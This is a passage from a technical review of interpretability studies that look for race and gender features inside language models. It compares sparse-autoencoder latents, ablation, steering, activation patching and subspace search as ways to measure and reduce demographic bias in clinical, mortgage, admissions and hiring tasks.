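If raising the latent makes a model more biased, switching it off might make the model fairer. Ahsan and Wallace first tested this on a simple writing task, asking the models to invent patients, including their race, for conditions that strongly activate the Black latent. They generated 500 patients per condition, then repeated the task with the latent set to zero. For comparison, they also added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to avoid stereotyped demographics.

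| Model | Condition | Share of Black patients, unchanged | With Black latent ablated | With added prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | History of cocaine abuse | 88% | 46% | 64% |
| Gemma-2-2B | High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 52% | 71% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Fibroids | 99% | 73% | 84% |

Ablation lowered the share more than the prompt did for all three conditions. Some of that drop may have come from rebuilding the activations from their latents, which can discard the reconstruction error. Ahsan and Wallace do not report a control run that rebuilt the activations with the Black latent left on. The effect was probably small. According to Neuronpedia, using this dictionary's reconstruction in the 2B model raises the text-prediction loss only from 2.94 to 3.05, while removing the activation altogether raises it to 12.44. However, the dictionary might reconstruct clinical text less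 well.

Ahsan and Wallace then moved to four tasks closer to real clinical work. In three, the model read an account of a hospital stay and judged whether the patient was at risk of a condition that the account did not already discuss. Each account had two versions, which differed only in whether the patient was described as Black or white. The fourth task used Q-Pain, a set of scenarios in which the patient should receive pain medication and the model decides whether to offer it.

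Each model's lean towards "Yes" was its logit for "Yes" minus its logit for "No", and the racial gap was the lean for the Black version minus the lean for the white version. All five gaps were statistically significant before any intervention, but they were not all in the same direction. In the pain scenarios, the 2B model leaned more towards offering medication when the patient was Black, and the 9B model leaned more towards it when the patient was white.

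This time Ahsan and Wallace ablated every latent whose clinical description concerned race or ethnicity, after removing false positives by hand. That left seven latents in the 2B model and nine in the 9B model. They summarised the effect as the fractional decrease in the lean:

1 − (lean after ablation) / (lean before ablation)

If a lean of 2.00 falls to 1.94, for example, the decrease is 3%.

| Task | Model | Racial gap before ablation | Decrease in lean after ablation |
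|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 0.15 | 0.8% |
| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 0.18 | 1.1% |
| Pain medication | 2B | 0.17 | 0.01% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 0.51 | 2.9% |
| Pain medication | 9B | −0.20 | 0.3% |

These percentages measure changes in logits, not the share of decisions that changed. They also slightly understate how useful ablation was. Most of a model's lean should come from the patient's medical history, so even a perfect correction for race might barely change it. The racial gap is a better measure. Ablation reduced it by about 0.05 for fibroids, roughly a tenth of the gap, and by about 0.03 for gestational hypertension, roughly a sixth. The other three gaps did not change.

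Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race did better, reducing the gap in four of the five tasks. In the cocaine task, though, it overcorrected and made the model lean towards "Yes" for white patients. Ablating race latents in five consecutive layers, starting from the middle layer, was no better than ablating them in one.

Ahsan and Wallace conjecture that race is fairly localised in simple tasks, but more dispersed and more entangled with clinical concepts in realistic ones. If so, removing race could also remove medical information that the model needs. An auditor would then have to decide whether an active latent for a clinical concept actually encoded race. The conjecture resembles the dispersion explanation for the mortgage result, except that here dispersion has to explain why ablation failed after the search had succeeded.

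Besides complexity, the two kinds of task differ in how race can affect the output. The writing task requires the model to produce the patient's race, so a latent for the term "African-American" could affect that choice of words quite directly, whereas in the clinical tasks race can only matter by influencing a judgement about something else. The ablation may also have failed because it began too late in the model. Layers before the middle one could already have used the word "African-American" to alter the activations at later tokens in ways that no race latent captures, and ablating the middle layer and the four after it would not undo that. A direct test for dispersion would be to ablate progressively larger sets of latents, chosen without regard to their labels, and see when the racial gap closes.

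These results also limit how well a race latent could warn hospital staff of bias. In Northeastern University's *New research decodes hidden bias in health care LLMs*, Ahsan describes using a latent's activation to alert the user that race is informing the output. An active latent is evidence that the model has detected something associated with race. But in the clinical tasks, switching such latents off left most of the racial gap in place, so their activity alone would not show how much race had influenced an answer.

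### Demographic latents in other dictionaries

Ahsan and Wallace also found a race latent outside Gemma 2, in OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, using a public dictionary for its middle layer. The latent activates on "African-American" and "black female", and also on passages about cocaine, incarceration and armed robbery. The evidence for this model is only a handful of passages, with no AUROC or steering, but it suggests that the mixture of race and stigma also occurs outside Google's models and the Gemma Scope dictionaries.

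Neuronpedia's labels suggest more candidates. It describes a layer 13 latent in the 16k dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B as references to figures and events in African American history. In an older 16k dictionary for the original Gemma-2B, it associates a layer 6 latent with demographic statistics about racial groups, particularly African Americans. Language models wrote all these labels, and the labels can conflict. For example, a layer 24 latent in Gemma-2-2B has one explanation about the names and achievements of African American individuals, and another that mentions only that a higher education institution follows.

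*CorrSteer* (2025), which selects latents for steering by correlation, includes a Gemma-2-2B latent for "terms related to racism and social injustice" among those it associates with BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, though the correlation is only 0.147. Such a latent might activate on a newspaper article about discrimination but not on a loan application from a Black applicant, so it would need further tests to count as a race latent.

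Dictionaries can also capture other social categories, even in tiny models. Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *GPT and Prejudice*, trained a small language model on 37 novels by women, mostly from the nineteenth century, and then trained dictionaries with between 2,688 and 4,480 latents. They tested the latents on 665 short prompts that they had marked for eleven concepts, such as gender, marriage and class. Race was not among them. The clearest latent was for "male", at layer 6, with an average precision of 0.74. (Average precision measures how consistently a latent ranks prompts that contain a concept above prompts that don't, and 1 is perfect.)

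In the same dictionaries, "female" was the main association of 121 latents, against 74 for "male", but most of the 121 also responded to related concepts such as family or marriage. Mahran and Simbeck tentatively suggest that this reflects novels written from a woman's point of view, in which men are more often the objects of description. A dictionary can therefore give one group a latent that responds to it alone and spread a closely related group over many. Ahsan and Wallace found a similar imbalance at the middle layer, where there was a Black latent but no white one.

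In *Deciphering Cultural Representations in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Zou, Jiao and Hu (2026) report latents selective for particular cultures. These latents stayed selective when the researchers paraphrased the text or changed the task format. Ablating them hurt performance on questions that depend on culture, and steering with them altered the cultural knowledge the models generated. The study concerns culture rather than race, but its paraphrasing check would also be useful in searches for race features. A latent that responds to "African-American" and to other ways of conveying the same fact would be better evidence of a race feature than one that responds only to that phrase.

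### How the clinical and mortgage searches differ

The successful clinical search and the failed mortgage search both used 16k dictionaries on instruction-tuned Gemma models. They differed in almost everything else.

| | Clinical search: Ahsan and Wallace | Mortgage search: Tripathy and Buckmann |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-12B |
| Width | 16k | 16k |
| Layers | 12 (2B) and 20 (9B) | 12, 24, 31 and 41 |
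| Token positions | Maximum over the whole note | Apparently the last token only |
| Race cue | Self-reported race, with 4.3% of notes mentioning race | Racially associated names |
| Selection rule | Weight in one L1 probe that predicts race from all latents | Size of the race coefficient in a separate regression for each latent |
| Labelling | Rewritten from clinical notes | Method not stated |
| Result | One race latent at the top of each list | No race latent among the top latents |

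Token position alone could explain the opposite results. The Black latent activates on particular words, so taking its maximum activation over a note detects it wherever those words occur. A search at the last token of a mortgage prompt would miss a latent that activates only on the name.

The race cue is an equally plausible cause. The passages that activate the Black latent include explicit racial terms and indirect cues such as gunshot wounds, and the mortgage prompts contain neither. The clinical study doesn't show that the latent responds to names. The Q-Pain scenarios give patients racially associated names but also state their race, so any response could come from the stated race.

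Even if a race latent was active at the last token, the mortgage ranking could have placed it too low, or its label might have mentioned first names or places instead of race. The choice of layer is less likely to be the whole explanation, since Tripathy and Buckmann searched four layers, but the missing white latents show that the layer can matter.

Dictionary width alone is a less likely explanation, because both studies used the same width. A larger model may need a larger dictionary, but Gemma-2-9B is not much smaller than Gemma-3-12B, and its Black latent predicted race better than the one in the 2B model did. Differences between the Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models, or between the two sets of dictionaries, could still explain the results.

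Neither study tests these differences one at a time, though some of the experiments would take little work. Ahsan and Wallace have published their code and the index numbers of the Black latents, 6364 in the 2B dictionary and 14766 in the 9B one. Running the 30 names from the mortgage study through Gemma 2 would show whether either latent responds to a name. One could also add "African-American" to the mortgage prompts and take each latent's maximum activation over all tokens in Gemma 3. If a race latent then appeared in the same 16k dictionaries, the original failure would have come from the cue or the token position, and restoring the original settings one by one would show which.

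## Do race features drive biased outputs?

In Ahsan and Wallace's tests, increasing the Black latent's activation changed the models' answers, but ablating the race latents they had found left most of the racial gap in place on their clinical tasks. One possible reason is that the latents that detect race in a patient's note are not the ones that push the model towards a biased answer, in which case a search for one kind could miss the other.

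### Detecting a concept and producing it

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish latents that respond to particular text (input latents) from latents that make particular words more likely (output latents). To score latents on each role, they used the logit lens, which multiplies a latent's direction by the model's output matrix to list the 20 tokens it promotes most. A latent's input score is the share of its top activating tokens that appear on this list. To get the output score, they increased the latent's activation while the model read the neutral words "In my experience," and measured how likely the best-ranked token on the list became.

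Of 100 random latents scored from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, few had both a high input score and a high output score. One layer 8 latent activated on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Steering strongly with it only made the model repeat the word "school", as if finishing the phrase "primary school". A layer 22 latent with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 made the model write fluently about hair.

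Input latents dominated the first half of each model, and output latents dominated the last third. Ahsan and Wallace found their Black latents just before the halfway point, where a latent is more likely to detect a word than to produce it. However, the output score covers only the words on a latent's own list. A race latent could affect a decision to deny a loan without promoting racial words, because later layers can use the information.

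Arad and colleagues conclude that the text that activates a latent is a poor guide to how well that latent will steer the model. On a public benchmark of steering methods, discarding latents with low output scores improved results twofold to threefold. They cite earlier evidence, including Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), which tested whether steering latents could reduce social biases in Claude 3 Sonnet.

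### Correlation and attribution

Selection by correlation ranks latents by how closely their strength tracks a group label. Both the mortgage regressions and the clinical probe worked roughly this way, since they looked for latents whose strength differed with race. Selection by attribution instead ranks latents by their indirect effect, which is how much the model's answer depends on them:

IE(f) = log p(y | f) − log p(y | do(f = 0))

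Here y is the answer, f is the latent's strength, and do(f = 0) means running the model with the latent ablated. If an answer has a probability of 0.8 normally and 0.4 without the latent, the indirect effect is log 2, or about 0.69. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) used indirect effects to look for gender bias in GPT-2, and found that a few attention heads were enough to reproduce the whole model's effect.

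Measuring the effect exactly takes a separate run for every latent, which is too slow for a large dictionary. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, estimate it from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as a latent's strength changes. The cheapest estimate multiplies the latent's strength by the gradient at that strength. A more accurate one, called integrated gradients, averages the gradient over N steps between zero and the actual strength:

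IE(f) ≈ f · (1/N) · Σₖ ∂log p(y)/∂f, taken at strength (k/N)·f for k = 0, …, N − 1

Suppose a latent raises the log-probability by the square of its strength, so at strength 2 its true effect is 4. The gradient there is also 4, and multiplying it by the strength gives an estimate of 8, twice the true value. Averaging the gradient over ten steps, the number Marks and colleagues used, gives an estimate of 3.6.

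### Ablating stereotypes in Gemma-2-9B

*Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) reports that ablating individual neurons did little to reduce stereotypes in GPT-2 and Llama 3.2, and predicts that ablating latents would have a larger effect. Shan and Mueller had already run an experiment of this kind on Gemma-2-9B-IT in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025), using dictionaries from Gemma Scope.

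The model was given lists of eight words and told to write "Black", "White", "Asian" or "Hispanic" after each one. In the race-name task, the words came from a set of 400 first names, 50 for each combination of race and gender. The model matched the names' recorded race 94.9% of the time. In the race-profession task, the words were jobs, such as "janitor" and "engineer", for which no racial label is correct, so any consistent pattern in the answers is a stereotype.

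To measure the stereotyping, they compared the share P(c) of answers that gave each race c to a profession with an even split R(c) of 25% each:

KL(P‖R) = Σ_c P(c) · log(P(c)/R(c))

The normalised figures imply base-2 logarithms, so a profession's bias is 0 if the model uses all four races equally, 1 if it divides its answers evenly between two, and 2 if it always picks the same one. The average over 41 professions was 0.910. Each profession appeared only eight times, so changing a single answer shifts 12.5 percentage points from one race to another.

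For each task, Shan and Mueller selected the 100 latents per layer with the largest attribution scores and the 100 with the strongest correlations. They then ablated four sets: all the attribution latents, all the correlation latents, the latents in both lists (the intersection), and the latents only in the attribution list (the non-overlap). According to their appendix, they intervened at every other layer, so one ablation in a 42-layer model could include up to 2,100 latents.

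| Task used to select latents | Set ablated | Name accuracy | Profession bias | Change in bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 94.9% | 0.910 | – |
| Race-name | Attribution | 92.9% | 0.599 | −34.2% |
| Race-name | Correlation | 95.2% | 1.125 | +23.6% |
| Race-name | Intersection | 95.1% | 1.784 | +96.0% |
| Race-name | Non-overlap | 93.1% | 0.615 | −32.4% |
| Race-profession | Attribution | 94.3% | 0.700 | −23.1% |
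| Race-profession | Correlation | 81.1% | 1.011 | +11.1% |
| Race-profession | Intersection | 94.6% | 0.911 | +0.1% |
| Race-profession | Non-overlap | 94.5% | 0.653 | −28.2% |

Ablating the race-name attribution latents cut profession bias by 34.2% and cost only 2.1% of the model's accuracy on names. The race-profession correlation latents had nearly the opposite effect, costing 14.5% of the accuracy without reducing the bias. (The main text describes this result as a minimal improvement in bias, but the appendix gives an 11.1% increase.)

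Ablating the race-name intersection nearly doubled the bias, even though its latents both track race and affect the answer, and so ought to be the best candidates for driving bias. Leaving them out of the attribution set also made little difference to that set's success. The latents may have been helping the model to vary its answers, so the doubling may not mean that the model became more prejudiced. The score of 1.784 is close to the maximum of 2, which a model would reach by giving each profession one fixed label, whatever the label was. Shan and Mueller also report that intersection ablations, averaged over all their tasks, pushed 64.5% of the label shares to exactly 0 or 1.

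When the label comes after the word, Shan and Mueller correlate each latent with the race the model predicted. For names, the predicted race is almost the same as the recorded race. For professions, the prompt doesn't give anyone's race, so a latent selected by correlation tracks the jobs that the model pairs with a racial group. The correlation sets therefore don't consist only of latents that detect race in the input.

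### Latents for code and technical prose

Shan and Mueller then looked at what activated the latents with the highest attribution scores. The five latents they show respond to numbers and time frames, dates, programming syntax (two latents) and technical descriptions of algorithms. None concerns race. They propose that the model associates formal and technical language with competence, and competence with particular groups. On this account, ablating the latents weakens the stereotype without removing the model's information about names.

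The ablation does not test this account. All five latents come from layers 29 to 39, in the part of the model where Arad and colleagues found that the text that activates a latent no longer reflects what the latent does. A latent that activates on code might have responded to the rigid format of the task, which asks for a word, a dash and a label on each line. Shan and Mueller also found the same kinds of latent behind race and gender bias, as expected if these latents handled the format. The race-name attribution ablation raised perplexity by only 3.4%, so it did not break the format, but it could still have changed how strongly the model favored a label.

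The effect varied by profession. Bias fell sharply for sheriffs, engineers, cashiers and developers, but rose for janitors, sewers, carpenters and counselors. An association between technical language and competence might explain the drops for engineers and developers, but it less easily explains those for sheriffs and cashiers.

### Are bias and recognition independent?

Shan and Mueller conclude that stereotyping and recognising groups are "mechanistically independent", but elsewhere they describe race bias as "deeply entangled" with recognition. Their results give some support to both descriptions.

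The best evidence that recognition and bias are independent is that one ablation reduced bias and left recognition almost intact, while another damaged recognition and left the bias in place. These results would be hard to explain if both relied on exactly the same latents.

But the most successful ablation used latents that Shan and Mueller had selected for their effect on recognising race from names. Ablating these latents affected professions more than names, which suggests that recognition and stereotyping are not fully independent. The effect on names may have been smaller because the model's predictions are more confident there. An ablation too weak to change the label for a distinctive name could easily change the label for "cashier", which has no correct answer.

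Ablating the same number of random latents would help settle this. If random ablations also shifted the answers for professions more than those for names, the difference would be weak evidence of separate mechanisms. Shan and Mueller report no such control. Random ablations could also look like debiasing, because a model that picks races at random gets a perfect score on their measure. They also filtered out invalid labels, which made up more than a quarter of the outputs in the race-profession category, averaged over the ablation methods.

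A test on gender makes the missing control more important. Shan and Mueller ablated gender-profession latents and tested the model on pronoun resolution. On sentences that defy occupational stereotypes, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.6% with the attribution set, but also to between 78% and 79% with each of the other three sets. Since all four sets worked almost equally well, the choice of latents may matter less than the ablation itself.

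The strongest evidence against independence is that when the format was reversed, so that the model had to write the race before the word, every race ablation increased the bias and reduced accuracy. The benefit also nearly disappeared in Gemma-2-2B, where attribution ablations reduced race bias by only 2.5% to 3.9%, although that model was already much worse at recognising race from names. Shan and Mueller therefore have evidence that bias and recognition are partly separable in one model and one prompt format, but not that the model has a separate mechanism for racial stereotypes that would work the same way in a mortgage application.

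The better method depended on the attribute. For stereotypes about how much education a job requires, correlation ablation lowered the bias by 30.7%, while attribution ablation raised it by 75.5%, largely because the model began to answer "Bachelor" for almost everything.

### Selecting latents by the stereotyped answer

In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) tried to exclude latents that respond only to the mention of a group. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish. They covered age, disability, gender identity, physical appearance, socioeconomic status and sexual orientation, but not race, so their results apply to race only by analogy.

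One question describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book a cab by phone, then asks who was uncomfortable using the phone. With no further evidence, "grandfather" is the stereotyped answer. They added each answer in turn to the same question and compared how strongly each latent activated at the answer token. For each category, layer and model component, they kept the three latents whose activation differed most between answers, which excludes latents that respond equally to both people.

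However, the contrast does not fully remove the group, because the two answers name different people. A latent for old age should activate on "grandfather" and not on "grandson", whether or not it has anything to do with phones. This could help explain why, of the 139 selected latents in one Llama dictionary that had ready-made descriptions, 123 matched the category used to select them. They included latents for gendered pronouns, family roles, body size and chronic illness.

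The latents' effects were much less predictable than their labels. Tumurchuluun and colleagues ablated the latents one at a time and measured bias on a separate set of stereotypes. The table shows the average change in their bias score for each set of dictionaries, with negative numbers meaning less bias.

| Dictionaries | Latents ablated | Active latents per token (L0) | Average change in bias | Share of effects that reduced bias |
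|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, English-trained | 535 | 50 | −0.055 | 62.5% |
| Gemma, English-trained | 744 | about 158 | −0.016 | 58.1% |
| Qwen, multilingual | 702 | about 26,893 | −0.0008 | 50.6% |
| Llama, multilingual | 499 | about 10,827 | +0.0002 | 43.4% |

Even in the dictionaries with the largest effect, more than a third of the ablations failed to reduce bias. Ablations in those dictionaries increased bias about disability by 0.280 on average, but in Gemma they reduced it by 0.090. No latent had a consistent effect across social categories. Tumurchuluun and colleagues point out that a latent can be more active during a stereotyped answer because it supports the opposite association, so removing it increases bias.

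The near-zero averages for the multilingual dictionaries are weak evidence about single latents. Each dictionary has 32,768 latents, and the one for Qwen activates about four fifths of them at every token. Removing one of 26,893 active latents should have very little effect, whatever that latent represents.

In all four cases, the intervention also discarded the reconstruction error, and Tumurchuluun and colleagues report no control run measuring how much this alone changed the bias.

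They also found that probes detected the stereotyped answer best in the middle layers, while activations influenced the output most at the last layer, a gap of 36% to 53% of the model's depth. A late peak in influence is partly expected, because the model computes its answer directly from the final layer. Still, a researcher who picks the layer where a concept is easiest to detect may pick one where it has little effect on the output yet.

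### When a search for labels works, and what it leaves out

Latents whose labels name the attribute behind a bias sometimes drive that bias. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. On balanced data, its predictions matched gender 87.4% of the time and profession only 61.9%. They had a person look through the latents that influenced the classifier and ablated those that seemed to concern gender. Accuracy rose to 88.5% for profession and fell to 54.0% for gender, close to chance.

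The post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* argues that this task is too simple to validate the method because latents for specific words are enough to solve it. A biography repeatedly indicates gender through words such as "she" and "his". A mortgage application with a racially associated name has no similarly repeated words that indicate race, so success with gender is weak evidence that labels would be enough there.

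In *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) also compare ways to select latents for gender debiasing. They did not test racial debiasing, and their model, CLIP, matches images to text instead of generating language. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, they measured how far the gender mix in search results departed from the mix in the dataset. The score was 0.114 before they removed any latents. Removing 16 latents chosen by a linear probe raised it to 0.260, whereas removing 16 whose value distributions differed most between men and women lowered it to 0.061. Choosing latents by how well they matched a written description of the gender lowered it only to 0.101. On a second dataset, the probe's choices worked well, so neither method is reliably better.

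In the mortgage study, Tripathy and Buckmann discarded latents that varied with race but had no racial meaning. This was the right way to find a race latent, but it could not show whether any discarded latent carried the effect of race on the decision. A latent labelled "credit history" or "formal documents" could carry that effect, and only an intervention would reveal it.

One could test all 16,384 latents at layer 24 without reading a single label. Let m be the logit for approval minus the logit for denial. Steering changes latent j from f_j(h) to f_j(h + αμ), and its contribution to the decision is approximately:

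c_j ≈ (average of ∂m/∂f_j along the push) · (f_j(h + αμ) − f_j(h))

This is the integrated-gradients formula with the unsteered activation as the starting point instead of zero. Steering is needed because there was hardly any racial gap without it. Running the same calculation with the placebo vectors, scaled to the same length, would identify latents that respond to any change of that size.

Marks and colleagues also treat the reconstruction error as a component of the model and measure its indirect effect. With this addition, the test could distinguish between the explanations for the mortgage result. If a few latents accounted for most of the change in m, the effect of race would be localised, even if their labels had nothing to do with race. Small contributions from hundreds of latents would support the dispersion explanation. If most of the effect came from the reconstruction error,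 the dictionary would have missed the relevant information, so no ranking of its latents could have found it.

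## Is race more widely distributed inside models than other attributes?

The dispersion explanation would be more convincing if models spread race more widely than the attributes that dictionaries capture, such as gender. Researchers can study this without a dictionary by changing activations directly and measuring how much change is needed to alter the output.

Race could be widely distributed in several senses. Many layers might each contribute some of the information, or many token positions might hold it. Within one activation, it might take up many dimensions. A model might also use one direction for race in hiring decisions and another in college admissions. Evidence for one kind of spread is not evidence for the others. Suppose four layers each add a quarter of the same race vector to the residual stream. Changing one layer's contribution removes only a quarter of the vector, so race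 looks dispersed across layers, but after the fourth layer the residual stream holds the whole vector along a single direction, which one latent could capture.

### Patching gender and race in patient descriptions

Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison of race with gender in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*. They asked OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open-source model, to write short descriptions of imaginary patients with a given condition. In these descriptions, 94% of multiple sclerosis patients and 98% of sarcoidosis patients were female, compared with about 76% and 64% of real patients in US studies.

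They then tried to change the patient's gender by activation patching. They ran the model on the sentence "The patient is Male" and copied the MLP output at the word "Male" into one token of the original prompt. (The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is the part of a layer that processes each token separately.) To find the best layer and token, they used a rewrite score:

rewrite score = (p* − p) / (1 − p)

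Here p is the probability of "Male" before patching and p* is the probability afterwards. A rise from 0.2 to 0.6 scores 0.5, because the increase is half of the largest possible one.

The score was highest at layer 18, at the last token of the condition's name. Copying the MLP output at its normal strength did not change the patients' gender, but copying it at double strength or more made all of them male, with little effect on text quality. The MLP output at the word "prostate", from a prompt about prostate cancer, worked just as well. It also worked outside medicine, switching the gender in 25 of 26 sentences about jobs such as nursing where the model had used female pronouns.

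Ahsan and colleagues studied race using two conditions, hepatitis B and sarcoidosis. The model made 74% of its hepatitis B patients Asian and 69% of its sarcoidosis patients Black. Patching affected race at layer 4 and at layers 18 to 20. Patching a single layer generally affected race less than it affected gender, so they also patched neighbouring layers together, up to five on either side. Averaged across the target races, the widest window worked best, and they concluded that race is more dispersed than gender.

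The results for individual target races, in their appendix, are more mixed. This table shows the highest share of patients with the target race that they reached with each method:

| Condition | Target race | One layer | Several layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis B | African American | 88% | 73% |
| Hepatitis B | Caucasian | 54% | 61% |
| Hepatitis B | Hispanic | 99% | 98% |
| Sarcoidosis | Asian | 92% | 84% |
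| Sarcoidosis | Caucasian | 61% | 70% |
| Sarcoidosis | Hispanic | 96% | 98% |

Changing race does not always require patching several layers, since patching one layer did better in three of the six cases. The comparison somewhat favours one layer, because the reported results include stronger patches only for single layers. Patching one layer worked less well when the target race was white, for both conditions. For the other races, it produced the target race in 88% to 99% of patients, which is close to the result for gender. Ahsan and Wallace similarly found a Black latent at the middle layer of Gemma 2 in later work, but no white one. Perhaps text mentions race less often when someone is white, so models represent it less clearly, but neither study tests this.

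Patching neighbouring layers together helped in one case and hurt in another, so the results don't fit a simple picture in which each layer holds a share of the information. When hepatitis B patients were changed to Hispanic at layer 19, patching one layer achieved at most 12% and patching three achieved 98%. But when the target was African American, patching layer 4 alone at normal strength achieved 72%, and adding layers 3 and 5 cut this to 8%.

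In another experiment, Ahsan and colleagues patched the residual stream at the last token of a prompt about a hospital stay, at layer 18 for gender and layer 20 for race. When they asked the model to state the patient's gender or race, it gave the intended gender about 95% of the time and the intended race about 78% of the time, and it never named the opposite group. Patching race also changed the model's medical judgement more than patching gender did. The model judged patients to be at risk of depression 8.25 percentage points more often when race was patched to Black than to white, and 3.5 points more often when gender was patched to female than to male, though both gaps varied a lot with the wording of the prompt.

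In this model, race is somewhat harder than gender to change by patching one place. The experiments measure how widely each attribute is spread across layers and, more roughly, across token positions. They don't measure how many dimensions each attribute takes up, because each patch replaces a whole vector.

### Searching for a race subspace

Nguyen and Tan (2025) replaced only part of the vector in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. They had Gemma 2B Instruct and LLaMA 3.2 3B Instruct decide on imaginary college and job applicants whose first names suggested they were Asian, Black, Latino or white. Gemma admitted about 62% of applicants with white-associated names and 50% of those with Black-associated names.

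To find where the models held this information, they used distributed alignment search, which looks for a subspace that carries the effect of one variable. It starts with two applications, a target t and a source s, that may differ in both name and qualifications. It runs the model on each, then builds a new activation for the target:

H(t)′ = P⊥ H(t) + P H(s)

P keeps the part of an activation that lies inside the subspace, and P⊥ keeps the rest. The new activation combines the source's values inside the subspace with the target's values outside it.

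The three-neuron example from the start shows how this works. Suppose the target has credit risk at strength 6, giving (2, −4, 4), and the source has the race cue and location at strength 3 each, giving (4, 1, −1). If the subspace is the race direction alone, the part of the source inside it is (2, 2, 1). The target has no race cue of its own, so adding this part to it gives (4, −2, 5). This is the activation of the target application with the race cue, and none of the source's location has been transferred.

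In a real model nobody knows the right subspace beforehand, so the method learns it from many pairs of applications:

R = argmin over S of Σᵢ CE(pᵢ, qᵢ(S))

pᵢ is the model's answer when the target prompt contains the source's name, and qᵢ(S) is its answer after the internal swap within a candidate subspace S. CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the two answers diverge. Training thus looks for the subspace R in which swapping activations best imitates swapping names. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of new pairs for which the two swaps give the same yes-or-no decision. Chance is about 50% because Nguyen and Tan balanced the answers.

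Accuracy at the last token of the prompt reached 85% for admissions (layer 10) and 84% for hiring (layer 12) in Gemma, and peaked at 72% or 74% in LLaMA (the paper gives both figures). Accuracy at the last token of the name reached only 66% in Gemma. That may understate how much information the name token holds, because the relevant tokens fall in different positions when names differ in length.

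As in the mortgage study, swapping names changes more than race, and training pushes the subspace to capture anything about the name that affects the decision. Calling it a "race subspace" therefore overstates how specific it is to race.

### Five hundred dimensions

The subspaces that worked best for reducing bias spanned 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions and 1,000 of LLaMA's 3,072. If race filled that much of the space, the dispersion explanation would look strong.

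But Nguyen and Tan chose the size of 500 dimensions, and they did not look for the smallest subspace that works. They found that smaller subspaces reduced bias better, because a swap interfered less with everything else, but also needed more training examples. With about 2,000 examples per task, 500 was the best compromise. The average activations of four groups can differ along at most three directions, because any four points fit in a three-dimensional space. The other 497 directions might hold differences between names within a group, or information unrelated to names.

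Their attempts to reduce bias suggest that the subspace also held information the model needed. For each set of qualifications, they calculated the standard deviation of the decisions (1 for yes, 0 for no) across the four racial groups, then averaged these over all sets and multiplied by 100. The resulting bias score runs from 0, when race never changes the decision, to 50, when the model always accepts two groups and rejects the other two. Replacing the values inside the subspace with their average over all races lowered Gemma's score from 13.54 to 5.75 in admissions, a 57% cut, and from 8.55 to 5.31 in hiring, a 38% cut. Deleting the subspace lowered the admissions score further, to 2.60, but made the model reject every job applicant, which should not have happened if the subspace held only race. Deleting 500 random dimensions made the model reject everyone in both tasks.

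Averaging worked less well on LLaMA. It cut the admissions score by about a third but reversed the order of the groups, so that white applicants did better than Asian ones. In hiring, it raised the score from 26.79 to 37.84.

Nguyen and Tan ran the search only for race. A search for an applicant's grades might also have worked best with 500 dimensions, so we can't conclude from that number that race takes up more of the space than other attributes do.

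### Does the subspace transfer?

They did test for spread across tasks by training a subspace on admissions and applying it to other tasks in Gemma. The original prompts described applicants in prose and implied race only through names.

| New setting | Bias score before | After averaging over races | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 7.28 | 2.67 | +4.25 |
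| Admissions, as a bulleted list | 9.50 | 3.11 | −37.19 |
| Admissions, with race stated | 22.32 | 4.83 | +20.50 |

The bias score fell each time, but only the hiring result looks like a success. With the bulleted list, acceptance dropped from about 41% to under 4%, which left the model little room to discriminate. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, replacing the whole activation with an average did about as well as averaging inside the subspace. Even in hiring, deleting 500 random dimensions lowered the bias score to 3.95 with a similar change in acceptance, so removing race information may explain less of the transfer than it seems to.

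Nguyen and Tan conclude that race representations are specific to the decision setting. They may be right, but a search that fits 500 dimensions to 2,000 examples could also have picked up quirks of one prompt format. A subspace trained on bulleted lists did reduce bias in prose applications, from 10.94 to 6.44, with almost no change in acceptance. If the model used unrelated directions for race in the two formats, a subspace trained on either one should fail to reduce bias in the other.

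### Labels, countries and languages

How a text conveys race could matter as much as the task. *Race, Ethnicity and Their Implication on Bias in Large Language Models* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026) compared direct and indirect cues in Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Its clinical sentences came from MIMIC-III, the hospital database that Ahsan and Wallace also used. Some sentences named the patient's race, and others mentioned only a language or country, as when a patient needed a Spanish interpreter.

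Probes trained on last-layer activations, averaged over all tokens, distinguished white, Black and Asian patients with 90% to 94% accuracy on direct mentions and 76% to 82% on indirect mentions. On machine-written toxic statements about four groups, accuracy was 75% to 78%.

The probes for direct and indirect cues learned different directions. Hu and colleagues used the logit lens to see which words each direction promotes. The directions for direct cues promoted terms such as "Asian" and "African", while those for indirect cues promoted places such as Russia, Vietnam and Haiti. Some of this difference comes from the data, since Russian was the most common language among the white patients and a probe could do well by equating "white" with "Russian". The difference would still matter to anyone looking for one race latent that responds to every cue.

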